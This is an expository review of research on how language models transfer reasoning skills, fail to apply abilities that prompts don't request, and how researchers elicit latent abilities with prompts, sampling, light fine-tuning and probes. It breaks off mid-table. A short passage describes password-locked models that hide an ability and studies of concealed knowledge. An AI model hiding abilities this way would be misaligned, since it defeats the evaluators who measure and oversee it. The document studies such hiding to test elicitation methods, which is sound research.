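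Training on long solutions had a different effect. Zhou and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with two models that other teams had made by tuning it further on long solutions that included checks and corrections. LIMO was trained on solutions to 817 mathematics problems, and s1.1 on solutions to 1,000 mostly mathematical problems. They also trained a version of s1.1 on the same questions, with answers that GPT-4o had shortened to about 420 tokens on average.

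| Model | LogiQA (logic questions) | GPQA Diamond (science) | ZebraLogic (puzzles) | CRUX (code) | Average tokens per LogiQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 65.4 | 50.0 | 26.4 | 69.3 | 414 |
| LIMO | 73.1 | 55.1 | 44.5 | 77.5 | 2,303 |
| s1.1 | 73.9 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 65.9 | 3,854 |
| s1.1 with short answers | 59.6 | 53.5 | 21.1 | 52.1 | 208 |

The two versions of s1.1 were trained on the same questions, so the differences between them must come from the answers. Training on long mathematics answers made the model reason at length about logic puzzles too, which usually helped. Training on short answers to the same questions made it terser than before, and its scores fell on three of these four tests. This is consistent with the idea that models learn mostly from the responses in their training data.

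Reinforcement learning on mathematics also carried over, although unevenly. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on LogiQA from 54.8% to 63.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 40.9% to 41.4%. Both were base models, so some of their gains may have come from learning to give answers in the required format.

These results are strong evidence that skills can transfer beyond the subject in which a model learned them. They are weaker evidence about transfer between directions of reasoning. In most of the tests, the model has to reach a conclusion that follows from the question or choose from several supplied answers. CRUX is the closest to a backward test, because some of its problems give a program's output and require an input that would produce it. LIMO improved on CRUX and s1.1 got worse, but the scores combine these problems with forward ones. Transfer between subjects also has limits, since models trained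 on mathematics could still be weak at ordinary chat.

### Reversed mathematics problems

In *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed the mathematics problems themselves. They had DeepSeek-R1 turn each answer in s1k, the set of 1,000 problems behind s1.1, into a question, and called the result r1k.

One original problem is to find positive integers that satisfy $a^3 + b^4 + c^5 = d^{11}$, with $abc$ below 100,000. One solution is $a = 128$, $b = 32$, $c = 16$ and $d = 4$. In the reversed problem, the model is given this solution and one other, and has to find the exponents. It can use the fact that all four numbers in the first solution are powers of 2 to find exponents that make the sum work, then check them against the second solution. This resembles induction, because the model infers a general equation from two cases, but a program can still check the answer.

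Deng and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the original problems, the reversed ones, or both. The table shows each model's average score across contest mathematics, MATH-500 and graduate-level science.

| Training data | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original problems | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 reversed problems | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 of each | 24.5% | 40.3% | Not tested |
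| 1,000 of each | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

Training on the reversed problems raised average scores by 1.6 to 6.8 points over training on the originals. The tests consist of ordinary forward problems, so practice at reversed questions carried over to forward ones. Chance may have inflated the largest gain, because nearly two thirds of it came from the contest, where the 14B model solved four more problems out of 30 (33.3%, up from 20.0%). The reversed questions also differ from the originals in content, so direction may not be the only cause of the gains.

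Mixing the two directions gave the 3B and 7B models lower averages than either direction alone. The 14B model did better with the mix than with the original problems, but worse than with the reversed ones. Deng and colleagues think that the two kinds of example give the model conflicting training signals. In support, they found that training on the mix left the models less able to tell a response to the right question from a response to its reversal. Preference training on pairs of such responses brought the 7B model's average back up to 38.6%.

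Different directions of reasoning don't always conflict in training, since other teams have mixed them successfully. *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners* (2024) trains a small model on forward solutions, backward questions and backward solutions, but the model reasons only forward when tested. For example, if Emma has two apples and Jack has three, the forward question asks for the total, while the backward question gives Emma's two apples and the total of five and asks how many Jack has. Working backward can expose a mistake, since a forward answer of six would mean Jack has four apples, not three.

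Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, also train models on both forward and backward examples. They identified 171 problems in standard mathematics tests that are easier to solve by working back from the goal. Smaller open models did poorly on these problems, and even GPT-5 got some wrong. The large commercial models rarely miscalculated, but they missed possible cases, relied on unchecked assumptions or ignored conditions in the question. For training, Liu and colleagues generate three kinds of backward problem, in which the model must use the answer to find a missing condition, infer what must have led to an intermediate result, or find an error in a faulty solution. They control the balance of forward and backward examples during training and report better accuracy.

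The 7B model's drop from 42.6% to 31.5% may therefore be due more to that particular training run than to mixing itself. Repeating the runs with different random starting points would show how stable the result is.

Training on reversed mathematics problems could teach a model to work back from a result without teaching it to compare uncertain explanations. In a reversed problem about apples, the total lets the model work out with certainty that Jack has three. In a question about a broken footbridge, a rusted fracture only makes it likely that the break is old.

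### Training on abduction itself

Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained models to produce and compare uncertain explanations. They used reinforcement learning on about 2,400 abductive problems, in which four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters had to choose between explanations, supply missing facts or infer hidden rules. The reward was the average of three scores:

$$R = \frac{r_{\text{cor}} + r_{\text{cov}} + r_{\text{dir}}}{3}$$

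Here $r_{\text{cor}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A judge model assigns the other two scores from the reasoning trace. The coverage score $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the fraction of the observed details that the trace addresses. The direction score $r_{\text{dir}}$ is 1 if the reasoning goes from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it starts from an assumed explanation and works back to the evidence, and 0.5 if it is mixed or unclear.

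One test question shows why coverage might help. Brad gazes into a fountain, then walks away whistling happily. The question is whether he made a wish on a shooting star or with a penny. A model rewarded only for correctness chose the star, on the assumption that Brad had seen its reflection in the water. The model trained with all three rewards chose the penny, on the grounds that Brad was looking into the fountain rather than up at the sky.

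The trained models scored an average of 7.4 points higher than the original models on 11 tests that weren't part of the training. Training on the same problems with the correctness reward alone accounted for 4.7 of those points. Every model improved on every test, including some tests of forward reasoning.

Salimi and colleagues also ran a matched control for two of the models, using the correctness reward and a similar number of deductive and general reasoning problems. This is the most direct evidence on whether other reasoning practice carries over to abduction. The table gives scores on ART, which asks for the better of two explanations, and NeuLR, which asks for a missing fact, along with the average change over all 11 tests.

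| Model and training | ART | NeuLR | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 65.3% | 35.0% | |
| General reasoning problems | 64.5% | 37.8% | −0.8 |
| Abductive problems, correctness reward | 71.8% | 38.8% | +5.9 |
| Abductive problems, all three rewards | 72.3% | 40.5% | +8.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, no further training | 70.3% | 31.5% | |
| General reasoning problems | 69.3% | 34.3% | −1.7 |
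| Abductive problems, correctness reward | 73.5% | 33.0% | +3.8 |
| Abductive problems, all three rewards | 78.5% | 35.5% | +7.3 |

General reasoning practice didn't help either model choose between everyday explanations, but it helped them find missing facts in formal problems about as much as abductive practice with the same reward did. Transfer thus seems to depend on how similar the tasks are, and formal abduction resembles deduction more than the story of Brad does. Both models had also had a great deal of reasoning training before the experiment, so they may have had less to learn from a little more of it than from a new kind of problem.

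The largest gains, on a set of murder mysteries, probably overstate the improvement in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 26.4% to 57.2%, and reached 56.4% with the correctness reward alone. Qwen3-8B rose from 23.2% to 46.8%, but it had scored 54.8% without this training on mysteries from the same collection in the team's survey. The survey used a different prompt and the two samples may differ, but the low starting scores suggest that the models often failed to give a usable answer. Without the mysteries, the average gain from all three rewards would still be 6.2 points for Qwen3-4B and 5.0 for the DeepSeek model.

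Training also changed how the DeepSeek model reasoned. By a judge model's count, it ruled out rival explanations 1.29 times per answer on average, up from 0.79, and changed course after finding an error 1.09 times, up from 0.69. Both behaviours are needed for the footbridge question. Training did not reward either behaviour directly, but the same kind of judge supplied part of the reward and might favour reasoning traces of this style.

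Training models to choose or assess explanations was a poor substitute for training them to produce explanations. When Salimi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on problems that required choosing or assessing an explanation, its score for supplying missing facts stayed at 35.0%. Training it only on problems that required producing one raised the score to 40.3%. The DeepSeek model scored 33.3% after the first kind of training and 41.3% after the second.

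## Whether models use abilities that a prompt does not ask for

An ability helps a user only if the model applies it to requests that don't mention it. Researchers have found many cases where a model answers a direct question correctly, then ignores the same fact when it predicts what someone will do or carries out an instruction. Reminding the model of the fact often recovers much of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the model had an ability it wasn't using. But most of these tests include only cases where the unmentioned fact matters, so a model that is merely cautious can score well. None of the researchers varied the tuning data.

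### One story and three questions

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, with 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of an important fact. In one, Mary takes a can of Pringles to a supermarket cashier, unaware that the chips inside are mouldy.

The model answers three questions about each story. In Mary's story, the first is whether she is likely to know about the mould, and the correct answer is no, because she can't see into the can. The second is whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and the correct answer is that she will pay. The third is whether paying would be reasonable, and it would be, given what she knows. A model that answers the first question correctly but predicts that Mary will report the mould has probably based that prediction on what is in the can instead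 of on what Mary knows.

Gu and colleagues also tried reminding the model of the first question and the answer it had given by including both in the prompt for the later questions.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
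| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on any of these questions. GPT-4o's 15.3% therefore means that it usually called the character's behaviour unreasonable.

Comparing results with and without the reminder gives a rough idea of how much of the gap comes from not using an ability. With the reminder, GPT-4o predicted behaviour 12.8 points less accurately than it identified mental states, which is roughly the loss from the extra step. Without it, accuracy fell another 33.3 points, so most of the loss on behaviour came from not considering what the character knew. On judgement, GPT-4o was 53.4 points less accurate than on mental states even with the reminder, so something else was wrong. It may have taken "reasonable" to mean wise in hindsight.

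General advice helped much less than the reminder. A system instruction to consider everyone's mental state lowered GPT-4o's behaviour score from 49.5% to 47.3%, and a request to think step by step raised it to 62.8%. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's response discussed at length what a neighbour who knew or suspected this would do, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. It did not mention that the neighbour had no way of knowing about the snake.

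Models trained to reason generally did better, but not consistently. DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.8% on behaviour and 65.8% on judgement. GPT-5, a later model, scored 98.5% on mental states, but 64.4% on behaviour and 40.0% on judgement.

### Measuring the gap

In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues defined the gap as a model's accuracy on explicit questions, which ask about a mental state, minus its accuracy on applied questions, which require using it:

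$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \text{acc}_{\text{explicit}} - \text{acc}_{\text{applied}}$$

For SimpleToM, the applied score combines behaviour and judgement.

| Model | Mental state | Behaviour | Judgement | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 28.9% | 26.2% | 71.9 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 100.0% | 69.6% | 3.1% | 63.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 83.4% | 50.7% | 74.0% | 21.0 |

These gaps seem to depend heavily on how the researchers score the answers. Gu and colleagues tested the same Llama and Qwen models, and their results give gaps of about 42 points for Llama and 52 for Qwen, which reverses the order. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each option, instead of having it write an answer. GPT-oss-20B, a reasoning model, therefore answered without its usual reasoning trace.

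The design of the questions may also exaggerate the gap. The character is unaware in every story, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and the right judgement is always "reasonable". A model with a slight preference for negative answers would do very well on the first question and very badly on the judgement, as GPT-oss-20B does. On two other benchmarks, where the explicit and applied questions are less closely matched, the gaps ranged from −7.3 to 13.7 points.

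Saxena and colleagues considered whether the models lack an ability or have it but fail to use it. A reminder greatly improved Llama's behaviour score, which suggests that it had the ability but wasn't using it. Adding a few steps of training on a similar question with its answer raised the score further, from 63.2% to 69.7%.

But the improvement didn't extend to judgement, where the score reached only 33.7%. When the researchers instead put the answered question in the prompt, Llama's behaviour score rose to 66.0% and its judgement score fell to 14.0%. If the example had led the model to consider what characters know, both scores should have risen. Saxena and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing understates what these models can achieve, but they don't rule out that the models lack an ability.

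### Flaws that go unmentioned

A model can also recognise a problem without mentioning it in its answer. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 654 requests, each with an image that made the request faulty. The requested object could be missing, several objects could fit the description, the facts could conflict, or the task could be impossible. For example, a user might ask the model to turn off "the computer" and put it away when there are several on the desk.

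GPT-4o pointed out the problem in 35.4% of cases and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in 31.5%. When Yan and colleagues asked about the problem directly, for instance whether the object was present, the scores rose to 65.1% for GPT-4o and 83.5% for o3. This suggests that o3 in particular often had the ability and didn't use it. The evidence for GPT-4o is less consistent, because on contradictory facts, the largest category, it scored 28.7% when asked directly and 32.4% when not asked.

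Yan and colleagues then told the models to write their reasoning and their answer in separate, labelled parts. GPT-4o identified the flaw in its reasoning 40.9% of the time but mentioned it in its answer only 17.7% of the time. The difference was 14.5 percentage points for o3 and almost zero for the four smaller open models. The researchers attribute the gap to training that favours compliance over objection.

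The format could also explain some of this difference. GPT-4o's answers mentioned flaws only half as often as its ordinary replies had, possibly because it had already written the warning just before the answer. Results from a different kind of test also suggest that models don't often reach the right conclusion and then leave it out of their answer. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) placed false statements in the reasoning of models that work with images. The reasoning reached the right answer and the final response gave the wrong one in only 22 of 24,451 traces. The models rarely questioned the false statement.

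Giving models permission to object or ask a question helped, though by very different amounts:

| Instruction | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | 31.5% |
| Be cautious, and question the request if necessary | 50.6% | 46.3% |
| Either answer or ask a clarifying question | 58.2% | 32.8% |
| Ask a clarifying question first | 96.3% | 94.6% |

When given the choice, GPT-4o asked a question 52.4% of the time and o3 only 13.8%. Nearly all of o3's questions were about the actual flaw, so its difficulty was recognising when to ask. The scores above 94% are less impressive than they look, because an instruction to ask a question hints that something is wrong, and every request Yan and colleagues tested was faulty. Their results therefore can't show how often the same instruction would produce needless questions about sound requests.

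Later models object to nonsensical requests more often, but progress varies by developer. Arena, a site that compares models, measured how often models detected such requests. OpenAI's models improved from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did much better than either company's models.

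Several model families detected fewer nonsensical problems with reasoning turned on. Arena suggests that reasoning training may teach models to solve whatever problem they receive without checking whether it makes sense. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning models similarly failed to challenge false claims 37–70% of the time when questions strongly presupposed them. When a trace ended by supporting a false claim, the model had recalled and built on evidence for it.

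### Requirements that nobody states

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested models as agents that operate a simulated iPhone. In one of the 205 scenarios, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two can listen to a podcast together, with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, with the balance far to the right. A good assistant would connect the AirPods, switch to mono so that each earbud carries the full sound, centre the balance, and resume the podcast, which pauses when the audio changes to mono. The agent can find the relevant settings by inspecting the phone.

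The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so many of its failures were partial. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures across all the models and found that agents often acted without looking for relevant information, turned on a main feature but missed the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

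The 48.3% figure doesn't estimate how often models fail ordinary users. The developers revised scenarios to make leading models fail, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also didn't let agents ask the user questions, although asking would sometimes be the best response.

On a later leaderboard, Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 53.2%, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 45.9% and GPT-5.4 Pro scores 43.9%. Each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, so they show no clear trend. The leaderboard includes no newer models, so it provides limited evidence about those of late 2026.

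In one scenario, a user asks the phone to delete old interview recordings to free storage. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four recordings, including two attached to unfinished tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, which has a much lower overall score, checked the task list and kept those two.

Among OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter suggest that what training emphasizes may matter more than raw ability. This is plausible, but they had no information about how these models were trained differently.

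Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) make a similar suggestion about conversation in *ProactBench*, which tested whether 16 models would act on needs that a user had implied but not stated. In one conversation, a user finishes preparing for an event installation and mentions loading the equipment into a hatchback the next day. A useful reply suggests packing in reverse order so that the items needed first come out first, while a reply that only wishes the user luck would receive no credit.

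After the user had signalled that a task was finished, GPT-5.5 offered this kind of help 37.2% of the time, while 14 of the 16 models did so less than 20% of the time. GPT-5.5 still ranked first when models from other developers judged the results, but its lead was smaller. On tests earlier in conversations, the best models passed over 70% of the time, and models that did well on standard benchmarks also tended to do well. Scores for help after a task were much less closely related to those benchmarks. Kimi-K2.6, for example, scored only 7.4%, despite beating GPT-5.5 on one coding test.

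Harfi and colleagues attribute the low scores to a behavioural default rather than a limit on ability, and conjecture that the post-training data mix contributes to this default. Their evidence on help after a task fits that explanation. Scores on the earlier inferences are linked to benchmark scores, so differences in ability could explain more of those results.

### When the unstated fact doesn't apply

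A model can give the right answer without considering a fact that the prompt leaves unstated. In early 2026, people on social media shared a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. A model that always recommended driving would get this question right without considering where the car has to be.

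Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on 100 pairs of questions. One version contains a hidden constraint, and a small edit removes it from the other. In one pair, a couch, which is too heavy to carry, becomes a lamp. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses that action when the constraint is absent, its selectivity is

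$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, whichever action it prefers.

| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but in nearly a fifth of the trials without one, it acted as if the constraint applied. All ten models made this mistake more often than they missed a real constraint, but DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. So the best models can use unstated facts well in short multiple-choice questions. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions.

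Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Driving is the right answer at any distance, because the car has to be there to be washed. But this requirement raised the models' preference for driving by only a roughly constant amount, as if it were one consideration to weigh against the short walk. Six of the models switched to driving only above a certain distance, which ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model.

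Testing with paired questions also changes how useful prompting appears. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on a separate test that included only cases with a constraint, but left its selectivity on the paired questions about the same (−0.04). Reminders and instructions to ask questions need to be tested on paired cases too. SimpleToM would need matching stories in which Mary has seen the mould, and Yan and colleagues' test would need requests with nothing wrong.

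### What could cause the gaps

Using a fact that the prompt doesn't mention may be harder than answering a question about it, because the model must notice that the fact is relevant, recall it and then act on it. Preference training may also have taught models to comply when they should object. Models may also lack practice because the tuning data contains too few ordinary requests whose answers depend on something the user didn't mention. These causes can operate together, and comparing finished models can't separate them.

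An experiment could separate them by giving three copies of one model the same amount of extra tuning:

- The first copy trains on ordinary requests, with responses that act on an unstated fact.
- The second trains on the same situations and inferences, but each prompt asks about the fact directly.
- The third trains on requests with obvious flaws, with responses that point them out, so it practises objecting but has little to infer.

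The researchers would then test all three copies on new pairs of ordinary requests. In one version of the footbridge question, two of the broken rods would have rust across the fracture, and in the other all the fractures would be clean. A model should infer an earlier break only in the first version. Other pairs would set a faulty request beside a sound one. Each possible cause predicts a different pattern of gains in selectivity:

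| Main cause | Ordinary requests | Direct questions | Obvious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little practice on ordinary requests | Large gain | Little gain | Little gain |
| Difficulty of the inference | Gain | Similar gain | Little gain |
| Training to comply | Gain mainly on faulty requests | Little gain | Similar gain on faulty requests |

The first row is what we would expect if models use the skills that their tuning data trains. If direct questions improved the footbridge answers as much as ordinary requests did, it would be hard to argue that the wording of the tuning prompts had limited the model.

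## How to tell a missing ability from an unused one

A latent ability, one that a model has but doesn't show, can produce the same scores as a missing one, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). Researchers therefore give the model help and see whether it succeeds. They can ask more explicitly, put solved examples in the prompt, sample many answers, or train the model very slightly. They can also examine its internal states instead of its answers.

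When a model succeeds at a task with a little help, that is good evidence that it already had the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because another kind of help might have worked. It is hard to decide how much help to allow, since enough help would give the model the ability.

### Explicit prompts and worked examples

The easiest test is a more explicit prompt, such as the reminders that narrowed the explicit-to-applied gap. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) examined whether models include solutions that defy cause and effect in stories and problem-solving answers. When asked for such content outright, three models produced it 80–87% of the time. This shows that they can produce it, though the paper warns against treating these rates as a general measure of capability.

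An explicit prompt can also supply part of the reasoning. Suppose a user tells a model to consider whether rust on the footbridge's rods means that they broke earlier. A correct diagnosis would show that the model can follow up the idea, but not that it could have come up with it on its own.

Worked examples give away less, because they show what kind of answer is wanted without discussing the problem at hand. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, instruction-tuned 90 models built on Llama-2 and Mistral. They compared the tuned models' scores with those of the base models, which had solved examples in their prompts. The scores were significantly correlated across tasks. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2:

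| Task | Guessing | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 25% | 0.7% | 58.2% | 51.0% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 33% | 36.9% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 14% | 14.6% | 14.0% | 13.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 33% | 33.9% | 37.0% | 80.7% |

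The base model's 0.7% on word problems is far below chance, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. A few examples brought it above the tuned model, whose tuning data contained no word problems. Neither examples nor tuning helped with the shuffled objects. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what tuned models can do, just as it limits base models. But the scores would also be correlated if some tasks were simply harder for every model.

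SNLI is the exception in the table, and it was one of the tasks in the tuning data. We can't tell from these scores whether tuning taught the model something new there or the examples in the prompt failed to bring out an ability it already had.

The team also varied the tuning tasks. When they tuned the model only on text generation, it scored 54.3% on QNLI, a test of whether a passage answers a question. Adding language-understanding tasks that didn't test inference between texts raised the score to 66.3%. Adding a related inference task as well raised it to 68.0%, and adding QNLI itself raised it to 74.4%. The overall trend was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the mix of tuning tasks affects performance, even though the team emphasizes the limits set by pretraining.

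### Many attempts

A researcher can also sample many answers and count a problem as solved if any of them is correct. The share of problems solved in $k$ attempts is called pass@k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that diagnoses the fallen footbridge correctly in 0.1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one correct diagnosis in a hundred attempts, and a 63% chance in a thousand. Li and Liu treat success when a model is given more attempts as the key evidence that later training only made an existing behaviour more common.

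Sampling works best where a program can check the answers and guessing rarely succeeds. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time, so a correct answer among ten samples is weak evidence of ability. For the footbridge question, someone would have to pick out the one good diagnosis among a thousand, and a person who can do that may be able to diagnose the problem without the model.

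### Very light training

Very light training can reveal an ability that prompting misses. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) found that training 10–100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task.

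A hundred 16-bit parameters hold 200 bytes, which is very little room for a new skill but enough for a shortcut, such as a preference for answering "yes". A convincing test therefore needs new problems where no such shortcut works.

Donoway and colleagues measure how much usable information the model takes in during training. Before training on each example, they record the loss on the correct answer, in bits. They add up these losses and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

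$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. If the losses on four examples are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model averages 0.5 bits on new examples, the excess description length (EDL) is $5 - 4 \times 0.5 = 3$ bits. If the labels were random, the EDL would be about zero, because nothing the model learned would help with new examples.

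A single example can help a great deal if the model only needs to find out which task to do. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example may show which kind of answer is wanted without teaching the model any arithmetic. *Bits That Count* measured the information needed for several kinds of task and found that bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less than teaching a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a few bits from one example were enough. Learning the answer format also produces quick early gains, so Donoway and colleagues advise measuring the loss on the answer alone.

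To check such methods, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best, showing the model solved examples or writing the beginning of its answer worked moderately well, and adjusting its internal activations did not work. A model that fails after seeing a few examples may therefore still have the ability.

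Fine-tuning can also make a missing ability look like an unused one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) notes that light fine-tuning can restore some knowledge that developers had deliberately removed. The paper therefore counts knowledge as concealed only if a prompt, password or other trigger recovers it without any change to the weights. This stricter rule avoids counting relearned knowledge as concealed, but it could miss unused abilities that only training brings out.

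### Reading internal states

Researchers can also train a probe to predict a property of the inputs from the model's internal states. If the probe works on new inputs, those states contain information about the property, though the model may never use it.

Probes can also pick up superficial cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to detect which capabilities a user's request calls for. On requests designed to mislead, the probes got every part of the label right only 58–62% of the time. According to the paper, other prompts or training might close the gap between its probes and the models' own answers.

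Laubrock's study compared probes with answers in much more detail, testing whether models can tell AI-written German texts from human ones. It tested six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Students wrote the human chat messages for the study and never published them, so no model could have memorised them.

Laubrock scored both the probes and the answers with $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well a judge separates two classes. For each text, the model's score is the log probability of answering "AI" minus that of answering "human". Imagine two AI texts with scores of 3 and 1, and two human texts with scores of 2 and 0. There are four ways to pair an AI text with a human one, and the AI text has the higher score in three of them, or 75%. This share is called the AUC, and

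$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here $d'$ is about 0.95. A judge that can't tell the classes apart gets 0, and one that ranks them the wrong way round gets a negative value. Adding 5 to every score would make the model call all four texts AI, but $d'$ would stay the same. It measures how well the model ranks the texts, not how readily it says "AI".

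| Texts | Probes, median $d'$ | Base models' answers, mean $d'$ | Post-trained models' answers, mean $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Although the probes succeeded, the models' answers were mostly close to chance or below it, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that started at chance, this would mean ranking about 41% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The answers got worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but $d'$ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Where developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, most of the decline came during instruction tuning.

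A classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe. The models had evidently kept ordinary information about vocabulary and style, but the probes' success does not show that they had worked out who wrote the text.

Laubrock therefore also copied internal states from one version of a model into another. Copying the base model's states for the text into the middle layers of the tuned Apertus model hardly changed the answers. Copying the states for the question and answer cue that followed the text raised $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41, almost the base model's 0.43. So by that depth, the two versions differed mainly in how they used the text to answer the question. In earlier layers, the states for the text also accounted for part of the difference.

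Putting labelled texts in the prompt as examples helped somewhat. With 16 examples, $d'$ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. In all five of Laubrock's comparisons with 16 examples, the post-trained models still did worse than their base models.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The models had to say whether each statement was true. Probes reached the highest measurable $d'$, 4.54, in every base model.

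| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time. Laubrock found a likely reason why they ranked the statements poorly. A probe trained on simple statements without negation ranked the negated ones the wrong way round, as if it detected whether the city and country belonged together but didn't account for the "not". After instruction tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

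Post-training made little difference to most models' judgements of varied facts stated without negation. The base models' answers on these facts were already nearly as good as the probes', so post-training had little unused information to bring out.

The tuning data may explain the opposite effects. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations in Tülu 3, which OLMo 2's developers used for instruction tuning, and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true and none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. The search could have missed unusual wordings, and many other parts of the data could have taught the model to handle negation. Laubrock therefore had to change the data to test its effect directly.

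### Two thousand labelled judgements

Laubrock tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations sampled from Tülu 3, with or without 1,994 extra judgements of German news texts. The human texts came from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, and two open models wrote AI texts on the same topics. Each judgement had the same format as the test question. There were five versions of the tuning data:

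- One had only the conversations.
- One added judgements with correct labels.
- One gave the label "AI" to the more formal half of the human texts and of the AI texts, so the labels followed a stereotype and matched the real author only half the time.
- One used random labels, to test the effect of practising the question without learning a valid answer.
- One kept the texts and layout but asked whether each text was about a given topic, to test the effect of practising any yes-or-no judgement.

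Laubrock trained each version three times. The table gives the average $d'$ of the models' answers.

| Added judgements | New texts like the training news | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
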